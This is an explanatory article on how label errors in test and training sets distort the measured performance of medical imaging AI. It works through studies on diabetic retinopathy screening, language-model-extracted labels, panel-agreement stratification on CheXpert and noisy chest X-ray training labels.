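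With only two possible answers, wrong labels raise a model's measured accuracy if the model matches more than half of them, and lower it if the model matches fewer. Random errors nearly always lower measured accuracy, because only a model no better than chance would match half of them. A model can easily match more than half of the errors it learned in training.

The same label errors can lower one score and raise another. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, a study of predicting diabetes in pregnancy from patient records, added false positive labels to its test set. The AUC fell, but average precision, which averages the PPV over different cutoffs, rose. This is probably because random guessing has an average precision about equal to the share of positive labels, so adding positive labels raises that baseline.

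### A national screening programme for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, so screening programmes photograph patients' eyes to find those who need a specialist. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on 736,083 photographs from 237,824 people in a nationwide Chinese programme. The model classified each photograph by whether it showed disease serious enough for a referral.

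Graders with qualifications from the English NHS labelled the photographs. One grader read every image. Another re-read all the positive images and a random 15% of the negative ones, and a more senior grader settled any disagreements.

The model had a sensitivity of 79.6% and a specificity of 91.6% when judged by these labels, well below the 92.5% and 98.5% from laboratory tests. To find out whether errors in the labels explained the gap, ophthalmologists re-read random samples of the images on which the model's result differed from the label. Two of them read each image without seeing the earlier results, and a senior colleague settled any disagreement between them. The last column extrapolates from the samples to all the images on which model and label differed.

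| Disagreement | Images | Re-read | Label overturned | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label positive, model negative | 9,339 | 880 | 560 (63.6%) | 5,943 |
| Label negative, model positive | 57,886 | 2,710 | 140 (5.2%) | 2,990 |

The total of 8,933 wrong labels is only 1.2% of the dataset. Wang and colleagues used these estimates to recalculate the model's performance.

| | Original labels | After correction | Laboratory |
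|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, per image | 79.6% | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| Specificity, per image | 91.6% | 92.1% | 98.5% |
| Sensitivity, per person | 88.1% | 96.0% | – |
| Specificity, per person | 84.6% | 85.4% | – |

(The paper's abstract mentions a rise in specificity to 98.5%, but that is the laboratory figure.)

These few errors had a large effect on sensitivity because referable disease was rare. The 5,943 wrong positive labels were less than 1% of the images but 13% of the positive labels, and each had counted as a case the model missed. Specificity barely changed because it is calculated over about 690,000 negative images.

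Most of the overturned positive labels look like plain mistakes rather than borderline judgements. Going by the published percentages, about 372 of the 560 images showed no diabetic eye disease at all. The most common explanation was severe short-sightedness, which also changes how the retina looks. Among the referable cases that the graders had missed, the most common sign was scarring from earlier laser treatment.

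Correcting the labels removes nearly all of the gap in sensitivity between the laboratory and the screening programme, but almost none of the gap in specificity. Even after correction, about 58% of the images the model flagged were false alarms. The laboratory figures are also only roughly comparable, because they come from an earlier version of the model, which the researchers had since retrained with a different network design.

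The bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues corrected labels only where the model disagreed with them. As in discrepant analysis, such corrections could only raise the model's measured performance. The researchers partly addressed this by checking a small sample of images on which the model and label agreed. The labels were wrong on 2.5% of 200 positive images and 0.1% of 1,000 negative ones, rates the researchers considered too low to matter much.

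The paper does not apply those rates to the whole dataset, but doing so lowers the corrected sensitivity from 92.1% to about 90.5%, so most of the improvement remains. However, the 0.1% rate is based on a single wrong label, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.56%. Applied to 632,457 images, the upper limit would add about 3,600 missed cases and lower sensitivity to about 85%. The original labels did make the model look worse than it was, but the size of the correction is much less certain than the single figure of 12.5 points implies.

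Wang and colleagues recommend re-reading about 5% of disagreements as a routine quality check. Their results better support re-reading more of the images that are negative according to both the model and the label, because most of the remaining uncertainty is in those images.

### Language-model labels as a test reference

Hospitals that want to check an AI tool on thousands of their own patients rarely have experts to label the images. Some use a language model to extract labels from the radiologists' reports instead. Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* describes one large practice that uses this method to compare the findings in its reports with the output of its imaging tools.

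*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) used a simulation to study how errors in labels generated by large language models affect the measured performance of diagnostic models. The simulation used 10,000 artificial cases at various levels of prevalence, and varied the sensitivity and specificity of the labels between 90% and 100%. The effect was largest for rare findings.

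Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have a finding and the imaging tool is perfect. The language model labels all 1,000 correctly, but its specificity is 90%, so it also gives a positive label to 900 of the 9,000 patients without it. The tool correctly calls those 900 negative, but the test counts each one as a missed case. The tool's apparent sensitivity is therefore 1,000 / 1,900, or 53%.

For a perfect tool, apparent sensitivity equals the PPV of the labels, so both fall as prevalence falls. The table assumes that the language model never misses a finding. The rows for 50% and 1% extend the same calculation.

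| Patients with the finding | Label specificity 99% | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

When one patient in a hundred has a finding, labels that are 99% correct are enough to halve the apparent sensitivity of a perfect tool. (The paper's abstract pairs the 53% figure with a label specificity of 95%, but by this arithmetic the specificity should be 90%.) For very common findings, labels that miss some cases make a tool's specificity look too low.

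The paper suggests writing the language model's instructions to suit the finding, with more emphasis on avoiding false positives when the finding is rare. This should help, but someone still has to measure the language model's specificity precisely. In the bottom row, a drop in specificity from 99% to 95% cuts the apparent sensitivity from 50% to 17%, and checking 100 negative reports would not be enough to reliably distinguish those two specificities.

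Real labels can contain errors of this size. *ModaLens* (2026), a study of models that receive a report along with the image, compared automated labels with a radiologist's labels for the same 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. The automated labels had a sensitivity of 89% and a PPV of 77%. A tool that matched the radiologist's labels exactly would appear to miss 23% of the positive cases if it were scored against the automated labels. The researchers repeated their analysis with the radiologist's labels, a sensible check for any result based on automated labels, and found an effect in the same direction.

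The simulation assumes that the labels' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, so the simulated scores are nearly always too low. In a hospital that already uses the tool, the radiologist may have seen its output before writing the report. If the radiologist accepted a false alarm, the report, the label and the tool's output would all contain the same mistake, and the tool's score would be too high.

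The simulation also starts from a known truth, whereas labels from reports miss whatever the reports leave out. In *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*, Li, Dere and colleagues (2025) compared labels from reports with the measured width of the heart, relative to the chest, in 246,904 chest X-rays. Labels from the CheXpert software and from a small language model both conflicted with the measurements, and the researchers advise caution in using either as a reference standard.

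### Scores by level of panel agreement

Labels from a panel of experts avoid these problems, but a majority label is a weak test of a model if the panel was divided. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, by Elangovan and colleagues, gives a simple formula for the score that another expert should expect:

$$E(\text{accuracy}) = p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of the panel that chose the majority label. If three out of five radiologists see an enlarged heart, about 60% of other radiologists should see it too and so match the label. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time, so on such images even a good radiologist would score hardly better than chance.

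The paper also gives a formula for F1, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{PPV} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{PPV} + \text{sensitivity}}, \qquad E(F_1) = \frac{2mp_d}{2mp_d + 1 - p_d}$$

where $m$ is the share of images with a positive majority label. F1 ignores correct negative answers, so it drops when positives are scarce. With $p_d$ at 0.9, the expected F1 is 0.90 if half the images are positive, but 0.15 if 1% are.

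Elangovan and colleagues tested the formulas on CheXpert's 500 test images by comparing the majority vote of the five radiologists with the answers of three others. The three were 95% accurate on average on images where the five were unanimous, and 63% accurate where the five split three to two, close to the predicted 60%. The formulas fit some findings less well. For atelectasis, the three radiologists were only 91% accurate on unanimous images and 73% accurate where the five split four to one.

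The average F1 fell from 0.89 on images with unanimous labels to 0.55 on images with labels split three to two. The 0.89 covers only findings positive in at least 10% of the images. Including the four rarer findings lowers it to 0.71, so accuracy is the fairer comparison.

The study also tested four general-purpose AI models. Newer versions have since replaced all four. The table gives the F1 for the three radiologists, then for Google's Gemini 3.

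| Finding | Unanimous | Four to one | Three to two | All 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 0.98 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.78 |
| Lung opacity | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.86 / 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.70 / 0.35 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.66 |

The average gap in F1 between radiologists and models was close to zero on the images that radiologists disagreed about most. Overall scores can hide a gap on the images that radiologists agreed on. For cardiomegaly, Gemini 3 was two points behind the radiologists across all 500 images, but 35 points behind on those with unanimous labels. Elangovan and colleagues note that earlier claims of expert-level performance on CheXpert relied on overall scores as close as 0.60 and 0.62.

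Cardiomegaly is a poor example because only six of its 162 unanimous images were positive. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 found four of the six and wrongly flagged 13 negative images. Its accuracy was 91%, against 98% for the radiologists. Support devices are a much better example because the panel was unanimous on 345 images, nearly half of them positive. On those images, accuracy was 98% for the radiologists and 72% for Gemini 3. On the 50 images where the panel split three to two, accuracy was 67% for the radiologists and 62% for Gemini 3.

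Comparing two models on images that radiologists disagree about can also be misleading. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on images where the radiologists split three to two, but Gemini 3 was clearly better on those where they all agreed.

A second dataset, of about 200,000 mammograms, adds less evidence than its size suggests because no independent doctor had read them. The researchers instead used one of the panel's own answers, picked at random, as the independent doctor's answer. When the panel was unanimous, this answer was always counted as correct because it necessarily matched the panel's.

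The paper recommends that when experts do not score highly, scores should be reported separately for each level of agreement, with the number of images and the share of positives at each level. This is good advice for a test set that already has several readings per image, because it requires no extra readings and would have revealed the weakness on support devices immediately. In the knee study, too, most of the apparent benefit of AI came from images that the panel could not agree on.

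Reporting a model's performance only on images where all the radiologists agreed would be a mistake. These images are the easiest, and for most findings very few of them have a positive label, so the F1 on them will be imprecise.

A model that scores higher than radiologists on images they disagree about may not be detecting anything they missed. Suppose that 60% of all radiologists would call an image positive. A model that always gives the more popular answer will match the majority of a random panel of five on 68% of such images, while a random radiologist outside the panel will match that majority on 54%. The model is better at predicting the panel's vote, but may or may not be better at recognising disease.

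### Wrong labels in the training set

Researchers can correct the training labels, the test labels or both. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) deliberately added errors to training labels to study how much they matter. They used three sets of 15,783 chest X-rays, each with 7,103 normal and 8,680 abnormal images. One set came from two Korean hospitals, where a chest radiologist had checked every image against a CT scan. The others were samples from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert.

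The researchers randomly reversed between 1% and 32% of the training labels and trained the same type of neural network each time. They did not change the test labels. The table shows how the AUC changed compared with training on the unaltered labels.

| Training labels reversed | Korean hospitals | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.080 | +0.012 | +0.005 |
| 2% | −0.097 | +0.020 | −0.003 |
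| 4% | −0.107 | +0.041 | −0.005 |
| 8% | −0.118 | −0.031 | −0.048 |
| 16% | −0.197 | −0.014 | −0.022 |
| 32% | −0.176 | −0.111 | −0.028 |

Jang and colleagues concluded that neural networks are very sensitive to wrong labels, and that the public datasets seemed robust only because they already contained so many. Another possible explanation is errors in the test labels. Software also produced the test labels in the public datasets, and random errors in a test set pull every AUC towards 0.5, which makes the differences between models look smaller.

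The results are also erratic. Reversing fewer than 160 labels supposedly lowered the AUC of the model for the Korean hospitals by 0.08, while doubling the errors from 16% to 32% raised it slightly. The researchers trained for only 20 rounds, which they say was sometimes too few. Without repeated runs, which they call for, it is hard to separate the effect of the labels from chance in a single run. The significance tests do not help, because for CheXpert a drop of 0.028 counts as highly significant but a drop of 0.048 does not.

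The team also had doctors label public images as normal or abnormal. Three physicians who were not radiologists each read 100 images per dataset, and a radiologist read 200 per dataset, each one twice.

| Agreement with the dataset label | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Three physicians | 75%, 65%, 84% | 65%, 77%, 61% |
| Radiologist, both readings | 67.5%, 65% | 81%, 77% |
| Radiologist's two readings compared | 92% | 56% |

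The last CheXpert figure can't be right if the others are. A radiologist who matched the labels on 162 of 200 images in one reading and 154 in the other must have given the same answer both times on at least 116, or 58%. The ChestX-ray14 figures are far lower than those in the other 2020 study of normal and abnormal images, where text-mined labels agreed almost perfectly with a panel of radiologists. Part of the difference may come from how "no finding" is defined. Jang and colleagues point out that it means only that none of the listed findings is present, so a patient with another lung disease can have that label.

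Later studies suggest that moderate errors in training labels do less harm. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, trained models on labels that GPT-4o had extracted from reports on X-rays of the arm and shoulder. Their choice of how to treat the labels that GPT-4o had marked as uncertain made no significant difference.

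In *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, hospital records had missed 14% of the diabetes cases, and 18.5% of the recorded diagnoses were wrong. Correcting these errors in the training set had a negligible effect on the performance of a simple statistical model, but correcting them in the test set raised the model's average precision. A large neural network might have memorised more of the wrong labels. Still, a team with limited expert time should probably correct the test set first, then use methods such as active label cleaning on the training set. Without a reliable test set, the team could not tell whether cleaning the training labels had helped.
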